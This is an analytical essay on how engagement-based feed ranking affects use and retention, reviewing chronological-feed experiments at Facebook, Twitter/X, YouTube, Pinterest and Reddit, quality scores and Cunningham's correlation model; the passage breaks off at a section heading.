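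The effect is also surprisingly large. The boost increased the share of users who received a clip by only 16 percentage points. If the clips alone caused the results, one video of less than 30 seconds must have raised a recipient's total use by 13.5 percent and nearly doubled their late-night use. The change in the feed makes it likely that the system learned something, but the experiment can't show how much of the extra use that learning caused. It also didn't measure whether accumulated history keeps people from moving to a rival. A more direct test would be to hide the history of randomly chosen users from the ranking model and count how many leave.

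### Replies and likes as rewards for posting

Juan may also come back after posting a photo to see how people respond. If they respond, he may post again, which gives his friends a reason to come back. This is hard to study from ordinary records because people who receive more attention differ from those who receive less (Huang and Narayanan, 2020, *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*).

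*Estimating Network Effects Using Naturally Occurring Peer Notification Queue Counterfactuals* (2019) describes an experiment by Eckles and colleagues in which Facebook modified the feeds of randomly chosen users' friends to prompt them to give those users more likes or comments. The users did not see this change, so any increase in their posting was probably due to the likes and comments they received. Posting rose by about 0.7 percent, according to Luo and colleagues.

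Feedback has a larger effect than the prompts do, because most friends ignore a prompt. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) explains that researchers can estimate the effect of feedback by combining the prompts' effect on feedback with their effect on the author's behavior. If the prompts raised feedback by 5 percent and posting by 0.7 percent, for example, each extra 1 percent of feedback would raise posting by 0.14 percent (0.7 ÷ 5). The calculation is valid only if the prompts affect authors through feedback alone.

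The average also hides large differences between people. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which Twitter showed some users' posts to more people. The posts received more engagement on average, but those users varied widely in how they responded to it. Ranking could therefore increase the number of posts by directing attention to the people most likely to post again. X's boost for mutuals may have worked partly this way, since the number of original posts rose in the test.

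Unpleasant responses may also keep people posting. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) found that people who received negative feedback later contributed more, and more often, than those who received positive feedback. The study didn't randomize the feedback, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, ranking that provokes hostile replies could increase the number of posts while lowering their quality.

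### What viewer-side tests miss

An ordinary A/B test gives some viewers a new ranking, but those viewers comment on posts by authors in both the test and control groups. Suppose a new ranking makes viewers write 2 percent more comments, and the platform tests it on 10 percent of its users. If people in the two groups follow one another at random, every author receives about 0.2 percent more comments. Any resulting increase in posting is the same in both groups, so the test can't detect it. After the launch, every author receives 2 percent more comments, but there is no longer a control group to compare them with.

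For a small change in ranking, the effect of a full launch on retention is roughly

launch effect = effect on viewers with the same posts available + effect of the change in posts

A test measures a ranking's direct effect on visits but misses its effect through friends' posting, which can reverse the result. Suppose a new ranking favors professional videos over friends' photos and raises visits by 0.20 percent in a test. After the launch, people get fewer replies from their friends and post 2 percent less. If each 1 percent fall in friends' posts reduces visits by 0.15 percent, the drop in posting reduces visits by 0.30 percent, for a net loss of 0.10 percent. When a ranking favors friends' posts, as X's boost for accounts that follow each other does, the test understates the effect on visits.

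A longer test doesn't solve this problem, because both groups still draw on the same supply of posts. One remedy is to estimate the two links separately. An experiment on authors, like those at Facebook and Twitter, shows how feedback changes what people post. Another experiment can reduce the supply for some viewers, as Hu, Huang and Zhang did on a short-video platform by removing half of small creators' videos from the candidates for recommendation. A platform can also give the new ranking to whole communities whose members mostly follow one another, but this leaves far fewer independent units to compare, so small effects on retention become even harder to detect.

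### What a chronological feed would keep

People would also form habits and expectations around a chronological feed. The payments in Allcott and colleagues' experiment reduced the use of web browsers as well as social apps, and the result did not depend on how a feed was ordered. Ranking matters to habits and expectations because it can make sessions more rewarding or more frequent.

Notifications don't need a ranked feed either. An app could show the newest posts first and still use predictions to decide whom to notify. People could still save posts and return to them, although the app would no longer favor the posts they were most likely to revisit. Authors would still receive replies and likes, but those who posted often or at busy times would get more of the attention. The advantage of accumulated history depends much more on ranking, because in a purely chronological feed of followed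 accounts, the only history that affects what Juan sees is his choice of whom to follow.

When a platform moves a few users to a chronological feed, they immediately lose the benefit of their viewing history. But they keep their old habits for a while and usually still get ranked notifications, and their friends keep posting for an audience that still has the ranked feed.

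## What happens to use when engagement ranking is switched off

Facebook, Instagram and Twitter have each tested feeds in roughly chronological order on some of their users, and use fell every time. The published falls range from 3 to 38 percent, but they are hard to compare because the smallest is in minutes of use after ten days and the largest is in posts viewed more than five years after the test began.

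### Facebook's ten-day result

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost completely turned off ranking for 0.05 percent of users, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). That was roughly a million of Facebook's about two billion users. After ten days they were spending 3 percent less time on the site, and Cunningham and colleagues note that time spent was still falling when the test ended.

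Kantrowitz (2021) made the test public in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, using a leaked internal report. According to a passage of his article quoted in the blog post *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline, Facebook Made More Money*, people also hid 50 percent more posts, content from groups rose to the top, and Facebook earned more money from the feed.

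If time spent falls by 3 percent and revenue still rises, revenue per minute must have gone up by more than 3.1 percent. People may have scrolled quickly past posts they didn't want and so passed more adverts per minute. The company would gain from this for as long as people kept coming back, but it can't tell from ten days of revenue whether they would.

Facebook ran other such tests. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" and wrote that usage "immediately drops" wherever the company disables ranking. The employee also remarked that colleagues often took the value of ranking on faith.

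### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the best-documented experiment, with researchers at Meta, around the 2020 US election. For three months, consenting US users either kept their normal feed or got one that showed the newest content first. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they published.

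Cunningham and colleagues put the average fall in time spent at 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. The research team's own announcement, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), reports that people with the ranked Facebook feed spent 73 percent more time per day than the average American user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. Going from 1.73 to 1.37 times the average is a fall of 21 percent, not the halving that the two percentages might suggest.

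The same figures show that the participants were unusually heavy users. Someone who opens Facebook twice a week might react more strongly to a worse feed because they have less of a habit, or they might hardly notice the difference.

The fall of 21 percent surprised at least one expert, Dean Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017. Before he saw the results, he had written down a prediction of 8 percent, based partly on a leaked Facebook report and an experiment at Twitter (Eckles, 2023, *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*).

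His guess is close to what the 2018 test would imply if time spent responded as slowly as daily visits do. Platform staff at a separate workshop, the one behind Sigerson and colleagues' *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), put the time for daily users to show half the final effect of a ranking change at about a month. On that curve, an effect of 3 percent on day ten is about a fifth of the final effect, which would then be 14.5 percent. The average over the first three months would be

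14.5% × 0.58 ≈ 8.4%

So slow adjustment alone explains less than half of the 2020 result. Eckles hypothesizes that a feedback loop strengthens the effect over time. People with a chronological feed log in less, so they post less and receive fewer likes and comments, which makes them log in and post even less. But the two tests also differed in other ways. The 2020 participants were volunteers and heavy users, Facebook's ranking had probably improved between the tests, and the tests may have switched off different parts of it.

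### Twitter's holdback

Twitter's experiment has run for far longer. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021) reports that since June 2016 the company had randomly assigned 1 percent of accounts to a chronological feed and 4 percent to a comparison group with the ranked feed. Twitter assigned new accounts on the day they were created, and the assignment lasted as long as the account did. The chronological group had nearly 2 million daily active accounts (Huszár et al., 2022).

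This design avoids a weakness of the shorter tests, whose participants keep the habits they formed with a ranked feed. Accounts that joined Twitter's chronological group in 2018 never had a ranked feed. However, the comparison is slightly diluted because people in the ranked group could temporarily switch the algorithm off and still be counted in that group.

Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, used November 2021 data from the holdback to study insults and similar content that doesn't break the platform's rules. They found that people with ranked timelines viewed more posts in total. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the paper that the chronological group had about 38 percent fewer impressions a day.

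### The experiment on X in 2023

Unlike the researchers behind the other feed experiments, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked independently of the platform and tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, they recruited active American X users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them a small sum to stay on either the algorithmic "For you" tab or the chronological "Following" tab for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

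Among people who started on the chronological feed, all of whom had deliberately turned the algorithm off at some point, moving to the algorithmic feed increased use. About 82 percent of those who were moved said at the end that they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. An index built from several answers about use rose by 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.014).

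Switching ranking off had a smaller estimated effect on use than switching it on. The index fell by 0.055 standard deviations (p = 0.081), and the share who used X no less than before was 78.9 percent instead of 80.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the two effects on the index is 0.085, and the published confidence intervals imply a standard error for that gap of about 0.065. The two effects could therefore well be the same size, and the results don't show that only switching ranking on affects use. The asymmetry was clearer in politics, where switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction and switching it off had no comparable effect.

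The weak result on X is compatible with the 21 percent fall on Facebook. X gave the researchers no usage records, so they had to ask participants about their use, and someone who drops from 30 minutes a day to 25 may honestly answer that nothing has changed. Payment depended on using the assigned feed, which gave people some reason to stay. About 15 percent also said they had not mostly used their assigned feed, which shrinks any measured difference between the groups.

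*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a smaller study of X, dealt with the last problem by installing software that showed each participant only their assigned timeline on the Twitter homepage. In its first week, before assigning timelines, the study also logged every tweet that scrolled into view in participants' browsers. Recording behavior this way would make a test of use far more sensitive than a survey, although it would miss phone use.

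### Posts viewed, minutes and visits

The number of posts a person views can be split into parts:

posts viewed = active days × minutes per active day × posts per minute

If total posts viewed fell by 38 percent, people may have visited Twitter on as many days as before but viewed 38 percent fewer posts each day. They could also have visited on 21 percent fewer days and viewed 21 percent fewer posts on each, since 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.62. The first would hurt advertising in the short term but leave daily active users unchanged. The second would mean losing about a fifth of visits.

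One reason to expect people to see fewer posts per visit in time order is that a feed of followed accounts can run out. A woman who follows 80 people on Twitter may, after six minutes, reach tweets she has already read and stop. A ranked feed that adds posts by strangers never runs out. Some of the drop in impressions may therefore come from people who finished reading and came back the next morning as usual.

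Time spent and posts viewed can move in opposite directions. If Facebook's revenue rose in 2018 because people scrolled faster, they may have viewed more posts in less time.

The public evidence on return visits is mostly testimony. Cunningham writes that in experiments of this kind, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show substantially higher daily use in the long run, as well as more time spent. At Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, several platforms reported the same from their own long-term holdbacks and said the effects lasted for months or years. These people have seen the data, and their accounts fit the published declines in time spent. But the workshop paper gives no figure for daily users, so outsiders can't tell whether "substantially" means 2 percent or 20 percent.

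Dividing the number of daily active accounts in Twitter's ranked group by the number in its chronological group would show how ranking affected return visits. Twitter assigned four times as many accounts to the ranked feed as to the chronological one, so the ratio would be 4 if ranking had no effect. A ratio of 4.2 would mean that ranking raised daily use by 5 percent. The calculation should cover every account Twitter assigned, because an average over only the accounts active in a given month leaves out people who quit, whom a retention measure is meant to capture.

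### What the chronological feed was like

In all of these tests, the two feeds differ in more than engagement predictions. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the ranked group gets the full production system, which may contain hundreds of other terms, including quality scores. The other group usually gets a feed that keeps some quality filters and variety rules. Eckles says a main reason the outcome was hard to predict was his uncertainty about such details, for instance how much spam an early stage would still remove. The 21 percent fall is the combined effect of everything Facebook switched off.

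The pool of posts that a chronological feed draws from matters just as much. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, argue that time order on Facebook is a poor baseline because the company assembled that pool on the assumption that ranking would sort it. The pool includes posts from every page and group a person has joined, with no penalty for accounts that post constantly. Facebook reported more than 1,000 new posts per user per day. If Juan looks at 50 of them in the evening and they arrive evenly, time order shows him only the last hour and twelve minutes, so he misses the wedding plans his sister announced at breakfast. Iyer and Schroeder expect a feed of only friends' original posts, newest first, to perform very differently. That seems likely, but the published tests don't show how large the difference would be.

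Ranking also affects whom people add as friends before any test begins. The Facebook employee who asked whether ranking was good argued that it leaves almost no downside to adding a friend, because the system will hide a dull friend's posts. According to Cameron and colleagues, the employee thought this had changed the meaning of friending from "I care about you" to something much weaker. When ranking is switched off, the dull friends' posts all reappear at once. Someone who had used a chronological feed from the start would have chosen friends more carefully, so the test makes such a feed look worse than it would be in the long run.

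On X, past ranking may have the opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that people switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative and activist accounts. They argue that users keep following these accounts after turning the algorithm off. Someone who returns to a chronological feed after years of recommendations therefore keeps some of the accounts the algorithm found, so switching it off only partly reverses its effect. I don't expect the two effects to cancel out, and which is larger probably depends on whether the platform connects friends or strangers.

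### One user at a time

Part of the measured fall in use may be time that moved to rivals, since a person bored by a chronological Instagram can open TikTok, which still ranks its videos. Meta can still use the test to estimate what would happen if it alone gave up ranking. If legislators required chronological feeds on every app, use of each would probably fall by less, because people would have no ranked feed to switch to.

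*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the people who write the posts also don't change in the 2020 study. The experiment captures part of Eckles's loop, because a participant who logs in less also posts less and gets fewer responses. But that participant's friends still have ranked feeds. If everyone switched to chronological feeds, the loop would affect the friends too, and use could fall further. However, people with few followers might get more attention than they did under ranking, and post more.

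### More content from untrustworthy sources

The 2020 study also recorded what people saw. The Center for Social Media and Politics gives these averages, with the change for people in the chronological group:

| Type of content | Share of Facebook feed | Change in time order | Share of Instagram feed | Change in time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
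| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

These changes are relative, so untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6 percent of the Facebook feed to about 4.4 percent. People also spent less time there. If the number of posts they viewed fell proportionally, they saw about a third more untrustworthy content in total (0.79 × 1.69) and less than half as many uncivil posts (0.79 × 0.57). On Twitter, the rate of marginally abusive posts was about 8 percent higher in the chronological group, but that group had 38 percent fewer impressions, so it saw roughly a third less of such content overall.

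Facebook's full ranking system showed people a smaller share of untrustworthy content than time order did, 2.6 percent compared with 4.4 percent. The experiment doesn't show whether the engagement predictions contributed to this reduction, because it didn't separate their effect from that of the quality scores. Ranking by predicted engagement alone might, for example, have raised the share to 6 percent, with the quality scores then cutting it to 2.6. Or it might have lowered the share to 3.5 percent, with the quality scores accounting for the rest of the drop.

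Chronological order is also biased, because it gives sources space in proportion to how often they post. A page that publishes 40 links a day gets 280 times as many places in the feed as a friend who posts once a week. If untrustworthy sources post more than most, they gain from chronological order however the engagement model would rank them. Eckles had predicted a large increase for a related reason: posts from groups would replace posts from friends, and much of this group material normally ranks poorly.

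The fall in uncivil posts is slightly more informative. Quality scores push such posts down, if they affect them at all, yet Facebook's ranked feed had more of them than the chronological one. Something else in the ranking must therefore have pushed them up, and predicted comments and reactions are the obvious candidates. The change in sources could also explain the fall, if posts from groups are more civil than posts from friends.

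To separate these explanations, a platform would need a third group whose feed used the engagement predictions without the quality scores. Facebook's two-year holdback comes closest to this, because it removed some of the quality scores and left the rest of the ranking in place.

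## When more engagement means less retention

Facebook's two-year holdback experiment on quality scores showed opposite effects on activity after one month and after two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month, users whose feeds lacked some of the scores were more active than the comparison group by most measures, with about 0.4 percent more impressions. After two years, these users were less active than the comparison group.

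A delay like this is possible because people click on an item before they know whether it is any good, and a disappointing one can leave them less inclined to come back. Suppose a platform shows two videos 1,000 times each. A misleading one gets 120 clicks and disappoints 90 of those viewers, while an honest one gets 70 clicks and disappoints 10. A feed ranked by clicks puts the misleading video first. But if each disappointment makes someone one percentage point less likely to visit tomorrow, and each satisfying video makes someone one point more likely to, the misleading video reduces tomorrow's expected visits by 0.6 and the honest one increases them by 0.5.

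Stanford GSB (2016) uses the term "traffic traps" for news articles that attract readers but then drive them off the site. For example, readers click on an article about a starlet's latest arrest, dislike what they find, and leave. The article still looks like a good recommendation by the usual measures, so the system may keep recommending it for a long time.

### YouTube's move to watch time

YouTube had this problem in 2011, when its recommendation system maximized clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives an example from Cristos Goodrow, who ran the site's search and recommendations. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight. A viewer who tried four such videos before finding the footage produced five views, so the system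 counted that search as more successful than one that found the footage immediately and produced one view.

On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Views fell by about 20 percent in a day. According to Goodrow, just as many people visited the site as before, and watch time rose significantly. YouTube described the result that year as "less clicking, more watching". It also explained that the system now counted how much a video added to the whole viewing session, including the videos watched after it. Shortening a video so that more people finished it would therefore not help its creator.

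This is the best-known case of a platform giving up engagement for something better, but it is weak evidence about retention. Watch time is also a kind of engagement, so one engagement measure fell while another rose. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later post by Goodrow on YouTube's blog as evidence that retention rose in the long term. The post mentions the drop in views and the company's belief that viewers would get more value, but gives no retention figure. Business Insider reported that the number of visitors stayed the same, but gave no comparison group. Still, if a fifth of views disappeared without driving people away, those views had done little to bring people back.

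The change also affected what people made. Goodrow recalled that creators called because they thought the site was broken. One had quit his job to make videos and now expected to go back to work. When misleading videos stop earning money, fewer people make them, which benefits every viewer.

Watch time was also a flawed measure, since people can spend hours on videos they later regret. By 2019 YouTube was developing a measure called "quality watch time", but Fortune (2019) reported that the company had not decided how it would work.

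### How platforms score quality

Quality scores don't depend on the viewer. Some come from paid raters who follow written guidelines. Raters can't read every post, so platforms train models on their ratings to score the rest. For news and information, YouTube's raters consider whether a video delivers what it promises, what expertise the subject requires, and the reputation of the speaker and the channel. YouTube promotes videos that its model predicts would score well and demotes those it classifies as "borderline", meaning they come close to breaking its rules.

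Other scores don't require raters. Facebook's "click-gap" score uses how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook, on the reasoning that a site popular only on Facebook is suspect. A platform can also measure how varied an item's audience is. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that appealed to people with different politics tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. This kind of score is based on engagement, but it gives more weight to 1,000 likes from several political camps than to 1,000 from one.

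In Facebook's holdback, the largest effects came from turning off the scores for clickbait and for ad farms, which are sites that exist mainly to show adverts. This fits the disappointment explanation, since both attract clicks from people who then don't find what they expected. The public account is good evidence that the effect changed sign, but not of how much the quality scores help, because it doesn't include how far activity had fallen after two years or whether people visited on fewer days.

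### Tabloid videos on YouTube

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensationalist, tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but that after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Goodrow, in a later post, reports an increase of 0.5 percent over two and a half months. The two accounts appear to describe the same change, and they are compatible if the early loss had become a gain of about the same size by then.

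A simple calculation shows how such a reversal could work. Suppose the demotion causes an immediate loss, because people miss the tabloid videos, and a gain that builds up as they come to expect a better home page. If the gain builds at the speed platform staff have reported for daily users, reaching half its final size in about a month, and watch time was 0.5 percent higher at the two-and-a-half-month mark, the effect in percent after t days is

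effect = −1.38 + 2.28 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

This gives a change in watch time of −0.5 percent on day 21 and +0.5 percent on day 75. The gain overtakes the loss around day 40 and eventually leaves watch time 0.9 percent higher. On day 14, when many launch tests end, watch time is still down about 0.7 percent. A team with a watch-time target would probably have dropped the change. The numbers depend heavily on the assumed speed, but any curve that fits the two published results must cross zero between the third week and the third month.

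Facebook's test of fewer notifications showed the same pattern. Both results concern time spent rather than visits.

### Pinterest without its diversity step

A feed can also lose users even when each item is fine on its own. Pinterest first scores each Pin (an image or video), mostly by how likely the user is to take actions such as saving it. A final step then spreads similar Pins apart. From 2021 this step used a determinantal point process, the method X uses for its top posts. In early 2025 Pinterest replaced it with a faster method that compares each candidate with the Pins placed just above it.

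In an April 2026 post on Pinterest's engineering blog, He, He and colleagues report that people saved more Pins on the first day after the company removed the diversity step. By the second week, they were saving fewer than users who still had it. Time spent was down by more than 2 percent after the first week.

The early gain is expected. If someone likes craft projects, the Pins with the highest predicted chance of a save are mostly craft projects, and without the diversity step they fill the top of the feed. After some days the person has seen enough of them. The problem also reinforces itself, according to He and colleagues, because the system learns from what people do in the narrower feed and then recommends an even narrower range.

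The speed of the reversal also helps explain why Kim and Lee's students watched longer when the suggestions were all alike. The students had each kind of list for only two days, too short for this kind of boredom to appear. Pinterest writes in its post that repetitive content probably makes people less likely to return, but it gives no figure for return visits.

In mid-2025 Pinterest began to use the same step to limit content with a higher risk of poor quality. When a flagged Pin is a candidate for the next place, the system looks for other flagged Pins shortly before it and calculates

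penalty = sum of 1/d

where d is how many places back each one is. Flagged Pins one and three places back give a penalty of 1 + 1/3 = 1.33, while a single one five places back gives only 0.2. The system multiplies the penalty by a constant and subtracts it from the Pin's score. Pinterest had often removed such content altogether, which sometimes made the feed worse when there was nothing good to put in its place.

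### Cunningham's model

Cunningham reconciles these cases with the experiments in which people used platforms less when a chronological feed replaced engagement ranking. The explanation uses correlations between the attributes of items. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. In this account, engagement and quality each predict retention but are negatively correlated with each other.

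Here the retention value of an item means how much showing it raises the chance that the viewer comes back. Suppose that across all the items a platform could show, the correlations are as follows (all three are invented):

- engagement and retention: a = 0.3
- quality and retention: b = 0.2
- engagement and quality: c = −0.3

If each quantity is on a scale where its standard deviation is 1, the weights that best predict retention are

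weight on engagement = (a − bc) / (1 − c²) = 0.36/0.91 = 0.396

weight on quality = (b − ac) / (1 − c²) = 0.29/0.91 = 0.319

and the correlation between the combined score and retention is

√(0.3 × 0.396 + 0.2 × 0.319) = √0.182 = 0.43

Engagement alone has a correlation of only 0.30 with retention value. If the relationships are linear and a platform picks the same small share of items with either score, the gain in average retention value over random selection is about 42 percent larger with the combined score than with engagement alone.

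Quality adds this much because it corrects an error in ranking by engagement alone, which favors lower-quality items. An item one standard deviation above average in engagement would have a retention value of 0.396 if its quality were average. But such items are on average 0.3 standard deviations below average in quality, which subtracts 0.3 × 0.319 = 0.096 and leaves 0.30. If engagement and quality were unrelated, the best combination of the two would reach a correlation of only 0.36 with retention value. A platform therefore gains more from measuring both when they conflict more strongly.

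The next table compares items that are one standard deviation above average on each score. The entries are their average distances from a typical item, in standard deviations.

| Items ranked by | Engagement | Quality | Retention value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Best combination | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Quality alone | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Engagement ranking beats showing items at random, which would score zero in every column. This comparison resembles the chronological experiments. But when a platform that uses the best combination drops its quality scores, it gets more engagement (1.00 instead of 0.70) and less retention (0.30 instead of 0.43), as Facebook eventually did in its holdback. So more engagement goes with more retention in the first comparison and less in the second, although the three correlations are the same in both.

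The model leaves out time, so it can't explain why the loss takes months to appear. It also scores items separately, so it can't account for Pinterest's result, which depended on how items fit together. The hardest part in practice is estimating an item's retention value, which isn't recorded in any log. Platforms have to estimate it from experiments or from indirect evidence such as surveys.

### Whether engaging items really are worse

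The case for quality scores is strongest if engagement and quality are negatively related. Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said they had found a large negative relationship, especially for sharing and for political and health content. In 2019 an internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. Facebook later published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links, and 60 to 80 percent of the posts failed basic checks, for instance because the account was anonymous or had copied the material.

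However, the most popular posts are an unusual group, and correlations among the posts that people see can be misleading. If a platform has four equally common kinds of post (engaging and good, engaging and bad, dull and good, dull and bad), engagement and quality are uncorrelated. Suppose the feed then drops the posts that are both dull and bad, as any sensible ranking would. Half of the remaining engaging posts are good, but all of the remaining dull ones are. Anyone who studied only this feed would find a correlation of −0.5 between engagement and quality, caused entirely by the filtering.

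Cunningham and colleagues raise this problem, but the workshop's participants thought there was often enough evidence for a negative relationship. The best public support for their view is indirect. When Facebook removed quality scores, impressions rose, so the scores must have been holding back items that people engaged with.

YouTube disputes that the pattern holds for borderline videos. Goodrow writes in his post that the company has seen no evidence that such videos are more engaging on average, and that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views than those saying it is round. This comparison is weak evidence because YouTube had been demoting borderline videos since 2019, which would reduce their views however engaging they were, and because few people make or watch videos about a flat Earth. A fairer measure would be the share of viewers who clicked on each kind of video when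 the site offered it in the same position.

### Sensitive content

Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, compares some engaging content to a car crash that people can't look away from but wouldn't ask to see again. Search Engine Land's report *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* quotes the comparison as the company's reason for using other signals besides engagement. The comparison suggests that a company that cares about return visits would have good reason to remove such content.

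Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as spam and misleading headlines, from sensitive content (nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech). Engagement ranking promotes both. His observations suggest that low-quality content drives people away, but sensitive content typically attracts them, so it raises retention as well as engagement. Asking users what they want doesn't reliably reduce sensitive content. Platforms have often been disappointed to find that users feel fairly positive about content the company considers sensitive.

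If we leave quality aside and assume that sensitivity has a correlation of 0.3 with engagement and 0.2 with retention, then by the same arithmetic, items one standard deviation above average on engagement are 0.30 standard deviations more sensitive than average. If the platform instead uses the combination of engagement and sensitivity that best predicts retention, items one standard deviation above average on that combination are 0.62 standard deviations more sensitive than average. Switching from engagement to retention therefore roughly doubles the emphasis on sensitive content.

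If the correlation with retention is only 0.05, the figure falls from 0.30 to 0.17, so aiming at retention helps but doesn't bring it to zero. It falls below zero only if sensitive content makes people less likely to return.

Cunningham gives no figures for this claim in the published excerpt, and other evidence is mixed. In a 2022 experiment, Twitter users rated posts from their own ranked timelines and were somewhat less keen to see more like them when the posts were political. The effects of making a feed less divisive also seem to differ between platforms. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports on several alternative rankings, including one that raised posts likely to bridge political divides and lowered those with insults and moral outrage. These rankings typically reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. The researchers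 don't know why the platforms differed, and time spent isn't the same as return visits.

Companies have other reasons to limit sensitive content, since advertisers, app stores, politicians, regulators and their own employees may object to it. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments or shares, and two other platforms told the workshop that they also rank political and health content differently. According to Cunningham, platforms prefer to justify such choices by pointing to retention or to what users want, because a direct judgment about political speech invites criticism.

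The published cases may overstate how often improving quality also improves retention. Companies benefit from announcing that a demotion pleased users and increased watch time, as YouTube did with tabloid videos, but not from announcing that one lost them visitors.

### Engagement and credible news on Reddit

Outsiders can rarely test how engagement ranking changes the quality of what people see, because they can't rerun a company's feed. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) simulated this effect for Reddit's largest politics community, where people post news articles and comment on them. He measured engagement by comments and quality by independent ratings of each publisher's credibility.

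The simulation needed to separate the appeal of an article from the effect of its position. Until 2017 Reddit published its ranking code, which for posts with more upvotes than downvotes used

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) − age in seconds / 45,000

A post therefore needs ten times as many net votes to make up for being 12.5 hours older. Moehring rebuilt these scores from archived copies of the page and compared neighboring posts whose scores were almost equal. Two such posts should be about equally appealing, so a difference in their number of comments must come from their positions. Being first instead of second raised the number of comments by 43.6 percent. Comparing all first and second posts would have suggested an increase of around 144 percent, which is too high because better posts tend to be first.

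He then estimated the tastes of about 8,300 active users, who had each commented on at least 25 articles, and calculated how they would have responded to the same 25 posts in other orders.

| Order of the 25 posts | Articles each user comments on | Share from high-credibility publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's actual order | 54.0 | 79.0% |
| By predicted comments, same for everyone | 65.2 | 79.9% |
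| By predicted comments, personalized | 66.4 | 79.0% |
| By predicted comments on credible articles only, personalized | 63.0 | 90.0% |

Ranking for engagement had almost no effect on the average credibility of the news people saw, but the effect varied widely between people. Just over half of the users were more likely to comment on credible publishers and the rest on less credible ones, and the personalized ranking showed each group more of the kind it already favored. The share of credible news fell for 41.3 percent of users, for some by more than ten percentage points. It fell most for those who had been reading the least credible sources to begin with.

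Personalization seems to have made little difference here (second row of the table). Using the same order for everyone produced only 1.7 percent fewer comments than personalizing it, and didn't substantially change the credibility of any user's news.

Moehring also tried a compromise that multiplies the predicted chance of a comment by a number below 1 if the publisher has low credibility. With a multiplier of 0.8, for example, an article from such a publisher with a 5 percent chance of a comment would rank level with a credible one at 4 percent. One setting raised the average share of credible news by 6.8 percentage points and reduced comments by 2.0 percent. The ranking in the last row of the table raised the share by 11.0 points and reduced comments by 5.0 percent. Comments therefore fell by about 0.3 percent for each of the first 6.8 points and about 0.7 percent for each of the remaining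 4.2, so a platform can get most of the improvement while losing fairly few comments.

The results don't contradict the platform staff who see a strong negative relationship between engagement and quality. Reddit's users had already voted these 25 posts to the top, and the community generally required people to post news articles under their original headlines, which leaves less room for spam and clickbait than on Facebook. A publisher's credibility is also only one kind of quality. A reader can enjoy an unreliable site and return to it every morning, which makes the site more like Cunningham's sensitive content than a misleading thumbnail.

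Moehring's simulation estimates how many comments Reddit would lose by favoring credible news, but his data didn't include visits, so it can't show the effect on retention. Reddit could lose 2 percent of its comments and still gain users if credible articles bring people back more often, or it could lose users as well if readers of less credible sites leave.

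## How feeds are trained on retention itself

Moehring had no data on visits, but platforms do, so they could train their ranking on return visits instead of comments or clicks. However, *PrefRec* (2022) points out that when someone starts visiting more often, nobody can tell exactly which recommendation caused it. A click is on a single post, but a person who returns may have seen a hundred posts the day before.

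One post also matters very little compared with everything else that affects whether Juan opens the app, such as a free evening or a message from his cousin. Suppose a post raises its viewers' chance of returning tomorrow from 60 to 60.01 percent. An experiment would need about 380 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. Detecting a rise in the click rate from 2 to 3 percent would take about 3,800 people in each group.

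Visiting habits change slowly. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, studied 2 million people who rarely visited a platform with billions of users. Five months later, only 2.3 percent of them had become frequent visitors. In a ten-month sample, the median time for this change was 14 weeks. A feed trained directly on such results would always be months out of date.

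### Early signs of a later return

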